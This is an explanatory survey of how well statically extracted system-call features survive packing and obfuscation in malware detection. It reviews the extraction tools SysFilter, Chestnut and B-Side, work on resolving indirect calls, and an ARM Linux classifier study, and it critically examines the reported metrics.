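# Robustness of statically extracted system-call features to obfuscation in malware detection

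## System calls, static analysis and what it means for a feature to survive

A malware detector decides whether a program is malicious or benign. Many detectors use a classifier, a statistical model that has learned from labelled examples which measurable properties, or features, tend to go with malicious files. Some features describe the system calls a program can make, which are requests to the operating system for services such as opening a file, starting another program or sending data over a network. Features are statically extracted when software obtains them by examining the program file without running it, as is often possible for system calls.

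Malware authors try to defeat static analysis by compressing or encrypting their programs, or by rewriting the code so that it behaves as before but is harder to read. How useful system-call features remain after these changes depends partly on how well tools can still read the program files and partly on what counts as useful, and published experiments do not all measure the same thing.

### From program to kernel

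The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, files and memory. An ordinary program cannot access these directly and has to make a system call, which the Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. On Linux, each system call has a number. *B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang et al., 2024), a paper on a tool that identifies the system calls in compiled programs, describes the mechanism on 64-bit x86 processors. The program puts the number in the `rax` register and then executes the `syscall` instruction. There are more than 350 system calls, including `read`, which is number 0, and `open`, which is number 2.

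Programmers seldom write that instruction themselves. They call a wrapper, a library function that makes the system call for the program. On Linux, the wrapper usually comes from the C library, glibc. For instance, the glibc function chdir makes the system call chdir. Most wrappers do little beyond copying arguments into the right registers and translating the error code afterwards, but some do more. The truncate wrapper, for example, checks which of two related system calls the kernel provides and picks one. There is also a general wrapper that takes the call number as an argument and can make any system call. A wrapper's name is therefore good evidence of the system call for chdir and slightly weaker evidence for truncate, but an extractor can't identify a call made through the general wrapper without also finding the number.

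An API call is, more broadly, a call to any library or platform function. It may lead to one system call, several or none (a function that measures the length of a string doesn't need the kernel). Working out which library functions lead to which system calls is a research problem. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) builds such a mapping and deliberately lists too many system calls rather than too few.

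On Windows the distance between the two is greater. According to Microsoft's *Using Nt and Zw Versions of the Native System Services Routines*, the native services run in kernel mode under names that begin with Nt or Zw, and user programs reach them by system calls. A typical program calls a documented Windows function, such as CreateFile, rather than naming a native routine. CreateFile passes the request to a system library, NTDLL, which makes the system call that ends in NtCreateFile. The software analyst Geoff Chappell notes that people sometimes call the native functions simply system calls, which is one reason the literature's vocabulary is loose. The part of a Windows file that a static tool can read most easily is the import table, which lists the library functions the file needs from the system, mostly API functions like CreateFile.

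Android runs on a Linux kernel, and an Android application can reach operating-system services only through system calls. *Analysis, Detection, and Classification of Android Malware using System Calls* (2022) gives this as a reason to use them as features, but acknowledges that they show low-level behaviour, somewhat removed from how a person would describe what the application is doing. Static tools for Android usually read higher-level features, such as API calls and permissions, from the application package.

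Gond and Mohapatra (2025), in *System Calls for Malware Detection and Classification*, treat system calls and API calls together as the core communication between applications and the operating system. This is reasonable for an overview but can mislead when the question is robustness, because a change that removes a name from an import table may leave the system-call instruction in place, or the reverse. A result about Windows imports or Android API calls is therefore evidence about system calls only by analogy.

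### Examining the file and running it

Static analysis examines a program file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a controlled environment, often called a sandbox, and records what it does. On Linux, a tool such as strace can record the system calls. Static analysis yields a list of calls the program could make, in the order they appear in the code, whereas a trace lists the calls made during one run, in the order they occurred.

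*Loupe* (2023), a study for developers of new operating systems rather than malware researchers, measured the gap between the two methods on the database program Redis. Static analysis of the compiled file found 103 system calls, while running the program's own test suite produced 68. Some of the 35 extra calls may be on paths that the tests never reached, and the static tool may have wrongly attributed others to Redis. The two totals don't show how many calls fall into each group.

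In principle, static analysis lists too many system calls and dynamic analysis too few, but this holds only for careful static tools. Thévenon and colleagues found that two earlier tools missed calls that real programs made, probably because the tools did not handle wrappers. They do not guarantee that their own tool finds every call, because perfect disassembly of arbitrary programs is undecidable, and they assume that the file is not obfuscated.

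Static and dynamic analysis can both require substantial computing resources. Reading an import table is quick, but tracing the possible values of rax through a large program is slow. B-Side needed between about 7 and 25 minutes for each of six popular applications, with up to 11.9 gigabytes of memory. It failed on 116 of 557 programs from the Debian Linux distribution, nearly always because the analysis had not finished after three hours. Dynamic analysis needs either kernel-level privileges, which give an attacker more to target, or a virtual machine, which takes substantial computing power, according to *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020). Commercial products generally run static checks first. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that static checks use fewer resources and are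 safer because the suspect program has not yet run.

Dynamic analysis can also fail, because the same program may behave differently on different computers. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied 7.6 million execution traces from 5.4 million real Windows computers. The number of actions a program took in a run, such as creating a file or changing a setting, varied six times as much between computers for malware as for benign programs. The worm Ramnit, for example, created many mutexes (objects that programs use to coordinate access to shared resources) only when it ran without administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7. A detection rule based on such a run would miss the worm on most other machines.

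Some malware also checks whether it is in a sandbox and, if so, hides its malicious behaviour. Kaya and colleagues measured how all this affects detection. Classifiers trained on sandbox traces caught about 95% of malware in other sandbox traces while wrongly flagging 1% of benign programs. On traces from real computers, at the same false-alarm rate, they caught about 17%, and training on real-computer traces raised this only to about 49%. Part of the gap arises because the malware in the real-computer data was harder to detect, having already got past a vendor's static defences. Accounting for that difficulty alone lowered the sandbox figure from 95% to about 60%.

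In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) compared static and dynamic features on 67,000 malicious Windows files from 670 families. Static features performed better, and adding dynamic ones helped only marginally. Behaviour missing from the traces greatly reduced the dynamic models' performance. However, the static features included file headers, text strings and raw byte sequences as well as imports, so the result supports static analysis in general but provides little evidence about calls in particular.

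### What the classifier receives

A list of calls must be converted to a fixed form before a classifier can use it. For example, a small backup program might send a file over an open network connection, one block at a time, and then delete the original if the user has asked for that. Its code contains the five system calls open, read, sendto, close and unlink (which deletes a file on Linux), in that order. If the file has three blocks and the user keeps the original, the program opens the file, reads and sends each block in turn, makes a final read that returns no data, and closes the file.

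| Form | From the file, in code order | From the trace of that run |
|---|---|---|
| Set | open, read, sendto, close, unlink | open, read, sendto, close |
| Counts | one of each | open 1, read 4, sendto 3, close 1 |
| 2-grams | open–read, read–sendto, sendto–close, close–unlink | open–read, read–sendto, sendto–read, read–close |
| Graph | open→read, read→sendto, sendto→read, read→close, close→unlink | the same without close→unlink |

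The set records only which calls are present. Aghakhani and colleagues used this form for Windows imports, with one yes-or-no feature for each of 19,168 functions. Dambra and colleagues found 28,667 imported functions in their files and kept the 3,732 that occurred in at least 1% of the files they used for selection. Counts add how often each call appears, but in a static list this is the number of places in the code that contain the call, which has little to do with how often it runs.

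An n-gram is a run of n consecutive calls, so the 2-grams in the table are neighbouring pairs. *NtMalDetect* (2018), which used Windows native calls, cites earlier work that applied TF-IDF weighting to sequences of one to four calls. TF-IDF comes from text search and gives more weight to items that are frequent in one file but rare across the collection. The n-grams extracted from a file can differ substantially from those in a trace. In the example, two of the four static pairs, sendto–close and close–unlink, never occurred in the run, and two pairs that did occur are absent from the static list. A model that learned its n-grams from traces will therefore not fit n-grams taken from code order, even when the extractor makes no mistakes.

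Using a graph solves much of this problem. A control-flow graph maps the program's blocks of instructions and the possible jumps between them. An extractor that follows this graph can record which call may come after which, so every transition in the trace also appears among the static ones. *Mal-Netminer* (2016) classified malware from graphs of system calls using methods from social network analysis. *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis* (Qian, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes many later detectors for internet-connected devices that derive features from call graphs and control-flow graphs. An extractor that follows the control-flow graph must, however, recover the jumps as well as the calls.

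Small changes to a program also affect the forms differently. If a later version of the backup program wrote a log entry between reading a block and sending it, the set would gain one member, write, and lose nothing, but the pair read–sendto would disappear.

### Packing, other obfuscation and stripping

Obfuscation means changing a program so that it is harder to analyse but behaves the same. Packing is a form of obfuscation that compresses or encrypts the original program and restores it when the file runs. In the simplest case, a short routine unpacks the original into memory and jumps to it, so a static tool finds only the routine and a block of unreadable data. Legitimate companies pack their software too, to protect intellectual property and prevent licence abuse.

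Other obfuscation leaves the program's code in the file but makes it hard to follow, for instance by hiding which function a jump leads to or translating instructions into a private language run by an interpreter inside the program. Dambra and colleagues reserve the word "protector" for tools that may combine several such methods with packing. They counted off-the-shelf packers or protectors in 22% of their malicious files, but their detection tools would have missed many custom-made ones.

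A stripped binary is a compiled program with function names and similar symbols removed. Developers often strip ordinary software to make it smaller, so stripping is not evidence of malice. Stripping leaves system-call numbers and the names of functions imported from shared libraries, because the program needs both to run. But if the program contains its own copy of the C library, stripping also removes the names of the system-call wrappers, so a tool that searches for "chdir" will find nothing.

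### Measuring errors

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 90 files, and 81 of those are malicious. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 81 out of 90, or 0.90. Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, 81 out of 100, or 0.81. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.90 × 0.81 / (0.90 + 0.81), or about 0.85. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that the detector flags, 9 out of 900, or 1%. The false negative rate is the share of malicious files that it fails to flag, 19 out of 100, or 19%. Accuracy is the share of all files that it labels correctly, 972 out of 1,000, or 97.2%.

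Precision and F1 depend on how common malware is in the test set. If the same detector scanned 100,000 files, 100 of them malicious, a false positive rate of 1% would produce 999 false alarms. Precision would fall to 0.075 and F1 to about 0.14. Many experiments use roughly equal numbers of malicious and benign files, so their F1 scores do not apply to an ordinary computer, where nearly every file is benign.

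Papers on system-call extraction use terms such as "F1" and "false positive" differently from papers on malware detection. Thévenon and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.81 for B-Side, calculated over system calls. A false positive here is a call that the tool listed but the application never made during its test suite. The score measures how well B-Side identifies a program's system calls, and the experiment did not test malware detection.

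### Three meanings of "robust"

A claim that a feature is robust to obfuscation can mean at least three things. It can mean that the extractor still finds the program's real calls after someone has altered the file. Testing this requires knowing the real calls, from the original file or a good trace. It can mean that the classifier still labels altered files correctly, as measured by its false positive and false negative rates on those files. It can also mean that the detector resists a targeted attack, in which someone who knows or can probe the detector keeps changing a malicious file until the label flips. Average error rates on existing files do not measure this resistance, because ordinary packing may defeat a detector by accident, while a targeted attacker selects the changes that work.

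Aghakhani and colleagues showed that a classifier can reach a correct verdict on a packed program without recovering the program's original imports. They packed thousands of benign and malicious Windows programs with UPX, a common packer, then trained and tested a classifier on the packed files with API imports as its only features. UPX typically keeps only one imported function for each library that the original program used, which removes most of the import list. The classifier still reached 89.11% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of benign and malicious files, where guessing would give 50%. The surviving information, which included roughly how many libraries the original program had used, differed between benign and malicious programs in this collection. The researchers conclude that packers preserve information that may help classification but does not necessarily represent what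 a program does.

A classifier can also be wrong when the extractor recovers every call correctly. The backup program above makes the same five calls as a program that steals a file and deletes it, so a perfect extractor would give the classifier identical sets for both. Kaya and colleagues' figure of 49% suggests that dynamic features have a similar limit, since those classifiers had records of what the programs did on real computers and still missed about half of the malware.

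Good accuracy on packed files is also weak evidence that a classifier will withstand a targeted attack. In a further experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier, this time on all their static features, with benign and malicious files from the same packers so that it could not treat a packer as a sign of malice. Its error rate was low. They then took malicious files that it had detected and added material typical of benign files without changing what the programs did. The classifier no longer detected the altered versions. The researchers had expected such evasion to be easier with packed files, because the static features of a packed file do not capture the program's behaviour.

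## How system calls are identified in a binary without running it

The best-known tools for extracting system calls from compiled programs come from research on protecting benign software, not on detecting malware. Linux's seccomp facility lets a program give up the system calls it does not need, so that an attacker who later takes control of the program cannot use them. Writing the list of necessary calls by hand takes expert knowledge of the program, but three tools produce it from the compiled file alone. They are SysFilter, presented in *sysfilter* by DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues; Chestnut, presented in *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* by Canella, Werner and colleagues (2020); and B-Side, the most recent, by Thévenon and colleagues.

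Because the lists are used to build filters, all three teams preferred to include too many calls rather than too few. A filter that omits a necessary call can stop the program from working, while one that permits an unnecessary call only provides less protection.

Thévenon and colleagues divide the task into four steps: disassembling the file, recovering its control-flow graph, finding where it makes system calls, and inferring which call numbers are possible at each of those places. The tools differ mainly in how they recover the graph and infer the numbers.

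### Disassembly

A disassembler turns the bytes of a program file into processor instructions. x86 instructions vary in length, so a disassembler that starts at the wrong byte, or treats stored data as code, produces instructions that the program never runs. According to DeMarinis and colleagues, perfect disassembly is undecidable mainly because of the difficulty of telling code from data and finding where each function begins and ends.

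Ordinary Linux programs are much easier to decode. The common compilers, GCC and LLVM, keep code and data apart and add a table of stack-unwinding information, which helps a program recover from errors. The table also gives the boundaries of the program's functions, and it stays in the file after stripping. SysFilter reads these boundaries and decodes each function from start to end. DeMarinis and colleagues describe the result as complete and precise, but this depends on the compiler. Intel's compiler, for example, still places data among the code.

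### Recovering the control-flow graph

A tool can easily connect most blocks of code because a direct jump or call contains its target address. An indirect call takes the address from a register or from memory, and the program determines that address only as it runs. Indirect calls are common in C programs that use function pointers and in C++ programs, where the function called may depend on an object's type.

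Suppose the backup program from the earlier example had one function that copies a file to another disk and another that sends it over the network. When the program reads the user's settings, it stores the address of the chosen function in a variable, and it later calls the address in that variable. If an extractor cannot link that call to the network function, it treats the function as code that never runs and leaves sendto off the list.

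*No Bit Left Behind* (2026), a paper on rebuilding compiled programs, notes that static methods often infer the targets of indirect calls from patterns that vary with the compiler and its version. SysFilter uses a more cautious approximation. It treats every function whose address the program stores somewhere, or "takes", as a possible target of every indirect call, because a program must take a function's address before it can call the function indirectly. Position-independent code, which can run at any location in memory and is the default on modern Linux distributions, helps SysFilter find these functions. Stored addresses in such code must be adjusted when the program loads, so the file lists where they are.

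The set of address-taken functions includes every real target of an indirect call, but also many functions that the program never calls indirectly. SysFilter therefore removes functions whose addresses appear only in code that the program cannot reach. DeMarinis and colleagues illustrate this with a program of eleven functions, four of which are reached by direct calls and start-up code. The address-taken functions and the functions they call add six more. Pruning leaves eight functions if the file is stripped and five if it still has its symbols, because the symbols show where each table of function pointers begins and ends. Stripping can therefore lengthen the list of system calls without changing the program's code.

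B-Side builds its first graph with angr, an open-source framework for analysing compiled programs. It then starts from the program's entry point, collects the addresses taken in the code it can reach, and links every indirect call to all of them. The new links may make more code reachable, so it repeats the process until it finds no new addresses. Most programs take only a few tens of addresses, but Thévenon and colleagues found that linking every indirect call to every taken address, without checking reachability, still overestimated the graph considerably.

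### Finding the calls and their numbers

If the disassembly is correct, a tool can find the call sites simply by looking for reachable `syscall` instructions. The instruction does not contain the call number, however, so the tool also has to work out what the `rax` register can hold at that point. On 64-bit ARM processors, the instruction is `svc #0` and the register is `x8`. Canella and colleagues say the rest of their method stays the same, which matters because researchers have also built a malware detector for ARM Linux programs. The meaning of a call number also depends on the processor mode. DeMarinis and colleagues give the example of number 102, which is the harmless `getuid` in 64-bit programs but `socketcall`, which gives access to the network, in 32-bit ones.

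The backup program opens its file with call number 2, open. The compiler could arrange this in several ways, and the methods for inferring the number differ in which arrangements they can handle. (`eax` is the lower half of `rax`, and putting a number in it sets the whole register.)

| How the number reaches `rax` | Local search | Use-define chains | Symbolic execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mov eax, 2` stands just before `syscall` | finds open | finds open | finds open |
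| `mov eax, 2` stands several blocks earlier | finds nothing | finds open | finds open |
| The program stores 2 on the stack and later loads it into `rax` | finds nothing | finds nothing | finds open |

A local search examines only the block that contains the `syscall` instruction and perhaps the blocks directly before it. Chestnut goes somewhat further, stepping backwards from the instruction and following copies between registers until it reaches a fixed number or a limit, which Canella and colleagues set at 30 instructions. They call this symbolic backward execution. Thévenon and colleagues, citing Chestnut's code, describe it as simple tracking of two kinds of instruction. Chestnut does not handle cases where several parts of a program reach the same `syscall` instruction with different system-call numbers, which its designers considered rare.

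Use-define chains, a technique from compiler design, link each instruction that uses a value to all the instructions that could have set it. SysFilter treats `syscall` as a use of `rax` and follows the links back within the same function. If one branch sets `rax` to 0 and another sets it to 2, the links lead to both, and the tool lists `read` and `open`. If the value comes from memory, SysFilter stops or issues a warning. In a study of about 30,000 Debian programs, DeMarinis and colleagues report only two, Qemu and stress-ng, for which the tool could not resolve the system-call numbers. Nearly everywhere else, the code set a constant and then made the call.

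Symbolic execution interprets the code with symbols in place of unknown values. In the last row of the table, the interpreter starts with `rax` unknown, records that a stack slot now holds 2, and copies the slot's contents into `rax`, so the system call number is 2 when it reaches `syscall`. Interpreting a whole program this way is impractical because every branch can multiply the number of paths.

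B-Side limits the work by starting near each `syscall` instruction. It picks a preceding block and executes forwards from there to the `syscall`. If the system call number in `rax` is still unknown, it picks a block further back, and it stops searching along a path once the number is known. The forward execution keeps to blocks that the backward search has already visited. Otherwise, a function called from many places, such as `memcpy`, could lead the search into every part of the program that uses it.

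### General wrappers and shared libraries

Even a precise search can list system calls that a program never makes if the program uses a general wrapper, which takes the call number as an argument. Suppose 50 functions use such a wrapper, each for a different system call. A backward search from the wrapper's single `syscall` instruction finds all 50 numbers. If the program only ever reaches two of those functions, the list contains 48 calls too many. The search may also fail to finish because there are so many paths to follow.

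B-Side tries to recognise these wrappers. For each `syscall` instruction, it checks whether the surrounding function always sets the system-call number itself. A quick use-define analysis settles most cases, and symbolic execution from the start of the function checks the rest. If `rax` is still unknown when execution reaches `syscall`, the number must have come from outside the function, so the function is a general wrapper. B-Side then identifies which argument carries the number and searches backwards from each call to the wrapper. Thévenon and colleagues checked the method on wrappers from three C libraries and from Go and Rust.

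SysFilter has a special rule for glibc's general system-call wrapper, but it stops or issues a warning if the program takes that wrapper's address. Chestnut also has a built-in rule for glibc, but Thévenon and colleagues found that Chestnut did not recognise the wrappers in Go programs or in musl, a smaller C library.

Most Linux programs are dynamically linked, which means they use library code from separate files. The program file contains the names of the library functions, but the `syscall` instructions are mostly in the libraries, so an extractor has to analyse both. B-Side analyses each library once, records the system calls that each exported function can make, and reuses that record for every program that needs the library. Chestnut also analyses libraries separately, because Canella and colleagues estimated that building a single graph of a program and all its libraries could take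 hours or days. SysFilter analyses a program and its libraries together, and imitates Linux's rules for matching a function's name to the right library.

Libraries contribute many of the calls. DeMarinis and colleagues found that even `/bin/false`, which does nothing except report failure, can make 40 system calls, because the code that loads its libraries needs them. The median program in their Debian study had 90, only one had fewer than 40, and none had more than 215 of the 347 available. Because start-up code adds the same calls to nearly every program, benign or malicious, those calls do little to help a classifier tell the two apart.

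Some programs also choose and load libraries, such as plug-ins, while running. SysFilter could determine the library's name for only about 37% of these load requests. B-Side's users have to supply the names, although fewer than 10% of the Debian programs in its evaluation loaded libraries this way.

### How accurate the lists are

Thévenon and colleagues compared the three tools in two tests. In the first, they recorded the system calls that six popular applications, including Redis, Nginx and SQLite, made during their own test suites, and scored each tool's list against the recording. In the second, they ran the tools on 557 Debian programs and counted the calls listed, but had no recordings to check them against.

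| | B-Side | Chestnut | SysFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on the six applications | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Debian programs analysed, out of 557 | 441 | 310 | 109 |
| Average calls listed per program | 43 | 271 | 95 |
| Dynamically linked programs analysed, out of 326 | 214 | 306 | 108 |
| Average calls listed per dynamically linked program | 55 | 274 | 96 |

B-Side listed every call that the six applications made in their tests. Two earlier tools, Chestnut and SysFilter, missed some calls even though their lists were longer.

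The averages for the Debian programs are less comparable, because each covers only the files that the tool could analyse. B-Side's average of 43 includes 227 statically linked programs, which contain their own copies of library code and average 32 listed calls. Chestnut could analyse four of these and SysFilter one. Dynamically linked programs give a better comparison, and B-Side's lists for them are still the shortest by a wide margin. However, a short list is evidence of precision only if it includes every call the program needs.

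SysFilter's success on 109 of 557 files also partly reflects how the files were chosen. Thévenon and colleagues selected files that contain their own `syscall` instruction, whereas most programs rely on libraries to make system calls. SysFilter requires position-independent code, which many statically linked programs lack. In the study by DeMarinis and colleagues, it successfully analysed 30,398 of 33,829 Debian programs, so the lower rate here is not typical of Debian software.

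The tools' designers reported better results. DeMarinis and colleagues used SysFilter's lists to filter system calls in 411 programs, including Redis, Nginx and SQLite, and ran about 38,500 tests without a failure. Canella and colleagues found that Chestnut's analysis of compiled files blocked an average of 288 system calls across 18 applications, leaving about 60 allowed. In contrast, Chestnut listed more than 250 for each of the six applications that Thévenon and colleagues tested. Differences in library versions or in how each team ran the tools may explain some of the gap. Until someone reconciles the results, the F1 scores are best read as one team's measurements on six applications.

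For malware detection, how much the lists of system calls vary between programs may matter as much as their accuracy. Chestnut listed around 270 calls for the vast majority of the Debian programs and SysFilter around 100, while B-Side's lists mostly ranged from 1 to 90. A classifier cannot learn much from a tool's lists if they are nearly the same for every file.

Information about the order of calls seems to be less accurate. Thévenon and colleagues also used B-Side's graph to divide a program's execution into phases, each with its own set of permitted calls. The tool listed 93 calls for Nginx, whose execution had 15 phases. Nginx would spend most of its time in the 11 large phases, which each permitted 79 to 83 calls. The researchers attribute such dense connections partly to the overestimated graph. Call graphs or n-grams from this kind of analysis would therefore give a detector many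 transitions that the program never makes.

### Recent work on indirect calls

Graph recovery is also where B-Side most often fails. Of the Debian programs it could not finish analyzing within three hours, 73% ran out of time while angr was still building the graph. Better methods for resolving indirect calls could shorten the lists of system calls and perhaps reduce the analysis time.

General-purpose tools find few of the targets. In *iResolveX*, Santra, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the targets that standard benchmark programs used while running and checked how many each tool had found statically. The commercial disassembler IDA found 16% on average, and the free Ghidra found 11.8%. Angr found 31.4% in a slow mode that timed out on the largest program, and 4.2% in a faster mode. These were 32-bit programs, so the figures may not hold for the 64-bit files that B-Side analyses. Still,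 they help to explain why B-Side's designers added the address-taken approximation to angr's graph.

Santra and colleagues' system, iResolveX, starts with a conservative analysis that lists an average of 196 possible targets per indirect call. A neural network then scores how well each target fits the call, for instance whether the two agree on the number of arguments. Another analysis adjusts the scores by tracing pointers backwards through the program. Dropping the low-scoring targets cuts the average to 109, while the share of recorded targets found falls only from 98.2% to 97.8%. However, the researchers chose each program's cut-off with the help of recordings from running it. Someone with only the file would have to guess the cut-off or keep every target.

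Other researchers train models to predict the targets of indirect calls directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Indirect Calls in Binary Code via Cross-Reference Augmented Graph Neural Networks*, represented each program as a graph that includes which instructions refer to which data. Their model reached an F1 score of 95.2%, compared with 51.9% for TypeArmor and 73.1% for BPA, two older methods that don't use machine learning. The published version of Callee, an earlier model with a reported F1 of about 94%, scored 43.9% on their files and 89.9% after they retrained it.

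Repeated code had inflated some of the earlier scores. In *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 15.9% of the functions in Callee's test data overlapped with its training data. After they removed the duplicates and kept files from the same software package together, Callee's F1 fell from 94.6% to 90.92%. Their new model scored 96.18% on a larger collection, against 88.37% for Callee. Its advantage was greatest when the evidence for a target lay far from the call in the graph or had no path to it. However, the test's only wrong targets were ones that source-code analysis had already ruled out, so the model did not have to reject functions that fit the call but are never its target, which are probably the hardest cases.

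AI agents do much better than conventional static analysis on at least one demanding test. *ICALL-BENCH* (Yao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 stripped files, compiled from 50 open-source programs with and without optimisation. The agents could use ordinary inspection tools but could not run the programs. To pass a file, an agent had to find every call target that the researchers had observed in 24 hours of automated testing and avoid the false ones they had planted. Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of the files and GPT-5.6 Sol 72%. BinDSA, a recent static analyser, passed none and was correct on 6.32% of the calls that the researchers could check. The agents' scores are upper limits, because some real targets never came up in testing.

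Each file took Claude Opus 5 about 33 minutes and cost about $12. This might suit an analyst studying one suspicious program, but it is too expensive for a scanner that checks every file on a computer. The accuracy figures in all these studies are for the targets of indirect calls in ordinary software, so they do not show how much a list of system calls would improve or whether the methods would work as well on malware.

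### Reading names instead

An approach that requires less computation is to read the names of the library functions that a program imports and look up which system calls each function can make. These names remain after stripping. Only the libraries then need the more computationally intensive analysis, and the results can be reused for every program that uses them.

*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* builds its table of functions and calls by taking the direct calls inside each library from the compiled code and the indirect ones from the source code, where the types of arguments and functions are still visible. This is possible even when the program under examination is unknown, because the common Linux libraries are open source. Matching indirect calls to functions by type is now widely used but has limited precision, according to Du, Kemerlis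 and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. The table therefore still contains system calls that a given function never makes. To compensate, the tool checks doubtful calls while the program is running, but a detector that works only from the file can't do this.

An import table also shows only that a function is available, not whether any reachable code calls it, how often or in what order. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) notes that most Linux programs make their system calls through libraries, while some use the general wrapper or contain the system-call instruction themselves. For those programs, and for stripped, statically linked ones, an extractor has to infer the system-call numbers from the code.

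A malware classifier can do without the lookup table and learn from the imported names themselves, as the Windows classifiers of Aghakhani and colleagues did. This saves work and avoids errors in the table, but the features then describe a program's API calls rather than its system calls. Two programs that make the same system calls through different library functions would have different features.

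### From benign programs to malware

None of the three extraction tools was designed for hostile files. DeMarinis and colleagues assume that the program contains no malicious components. Canella and colleagues assume that it is not malicious but may have bugs that an attacker could exploit. Thévenon and colleagues assume that files are not obfuscated, arguing that obfuscation usually slows a program down and that most of the software their users run will not have it. Malware authors often accept the slowdown to defeat analysis.

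B-Side's list may be incomplete even for ordinary programs, because angr may miss parts of the control-flow graph and the test for general wrappers is a heuristic. Ordinary files are easier to analyze because compilers usually produce accurate function boundaries, keep code apart from data, and set constant call numbers shortly before the call. Linux requires none of this, and obfuscation can disturb any of it, so the tools cannot rely on it in malware. The F1 of 0.81 therefore does not show how well B-Side would do on malware.

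The extractor also affects which system calls look suspicious. SysFilter listed ptrace, which lets one program inspect and control another, for 0.4% of the Debian programs in its designers' study, whereas B-Side listed it for about 17% of the programs in its own evaluation. For execve, which starts another program, the figures were about 55% and 39%. The two studies used different sets of programs, so the tools do not explain the whole difference. But a classifier trained on lists in which ptrace is very rare among benign programs could raise many false alarms if later given lists in which one benign program in six appears to use it.

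## How well detectors perform with statically extracted calls

Researchers have rarely trained malware detectors on statically extracted system calls. In the most direct test, *A Novel Static Analysis Approach Using System Calls*, Ramamoorthy, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained four kinds of classifier on calls read from ARM Linux programs. The best reached an F1 score of 96.86%, which suggests that even an incomplete list of calls can help identify malware. However, the published errors are counted per call rather than per file, and the researchers did not report a test on packed or obfuscated programs.

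### The ARM Linux experiment

The malware in this experiment targets internet-connected devices such as routers and cameras, many of which run Linux on ARM processors. Such malware is often difficult to analyze dynamically. Carrillo-Mondéjar, Martínez and Suarez-Tangil report in *Characterizing Linux-based Malware* that many samples do not run on an emulated device because it lacks the environment they were written for. Others stop working because the servers that control them soon change. These problems make static detection more attractive here than on Windows, where sandboxes are well developed.

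Ramamoorthy and colleagues randomly selected 1,117 malicious and 1,214 benign files from public collections, considering only files with fewer than 2,000 functions to keep the disassembly manageable. With radare2, an open-source reverse-engineering framework, they collected the names of system calls and wrappers from each file's global symbols, imports, exports and call references (places where the code calls a function). The tools in the previous section work out call numbers from the contents of registers, but Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe no such step, and their method relies mainly on names.

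The resulting table has 208,572 entries, each recording one call in one file, and covers 251 different calls. Malicious files account for 163,288 entries (about 146 per file) and benign files for 45,284 (about 37 per file).

The researchers sorted the calls into ten categories, including file system, process, memory and network, and ranked each call's potential for malicious use as High, Medium or Low. They then calculated several numbers for each file, such as how many calls it lists, how many of these are different, what share rank High and how often each category occurs. They also calculated a risk score in three steps:

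- The total rank score is Σ wᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is the number of times call i appears in the file and wᵢ is the weight given to its risk rank.
- The diversity score is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of the file's calls that have rank j. This is the Shannon entropy of the ranks. It is zero if all the calls have the same rank and highest if the three ranks are equally common.
- The final score combines the total rank score and the diversity score in a single number.

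As an invented example, suppose the backup program from the first section makes two calls ranked High (sendto and unlink), one ranked Medium (open) and two ranked Low (read and close), and that the ranks have weights of 3, 2 and 1. Its total rank score would be 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10, and its diversity score, with logarithms to base 2, would be about 1.52. A program that listed each of the five calls twice would have the same diversity score but a total of 20, because the total depends on the length of the list as well as on how risky the calls are. The malicious files list about four times as many calls as the benign ones, so they would tend to have higher totals even if both groups had the same mix of ranks.

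In a chi-squared test, which checks whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the ranks and categories were distributed differently in malicious and benign files. High-risk calls made up a larger share of the malware's entries. But with more than 200,000 entries, the test detects even very small differences. It also assumes that entries are independent, and calls from the same file are not. In a second test, the final score differed between the two groups.

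Each classifier received the name, category and rank of a call together with the numbers for its file. The four classifiers were logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both add up weighted features; a small neural network; and a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. The random forest, with 200 trees, did best, scoring 96.86% when it labelled an entry malicious only if the estimated probability was above 0.72. The others performed similarly, although logistic regression and the support vector machine missed slightly more malware and the neural network raised slightly more false alarms.

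### What the F1 score measures

Ramamoorthy and colleagues suggest that the classifiers did well partly because the data preserved the frequency and order of the calls. The file-level numbers reflect frequency, but the text features are single call names (1-grams), so the classifiers had no information about call order. The experiment therefore tests sets and counts of calls and provides no evidence about longer n-grams or graphs.

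The published confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong answers, counts call entries. For the random forest it reads:

| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Entries from malicious files | 158,223 | 5,065 |
| Entries from benign files | 8,820 | 36,464 |

The false negative rate is about 3% (5,065 of 163,288), and the false positive rate is about 19% (8,820 of 45,284). F1 hides much of this difference because it ignores correctly labelled benign entries, and malicious entries make up 78% of the table. A classifier that labelled every entry malicious would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 78% and an F1 of about 88%. The random forest does better, but by much less than a score of nearly 97% seems to indicate.

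The F1 calculated from the matrix is 95.8%, about one percentage point below the reported figure. The researchers may have calculated the reported figure at a different threshold. They do not describe a separate set of files for choosing the threshold of 0.72, and if they chose it on the test files, the best score is slightly optimistic.

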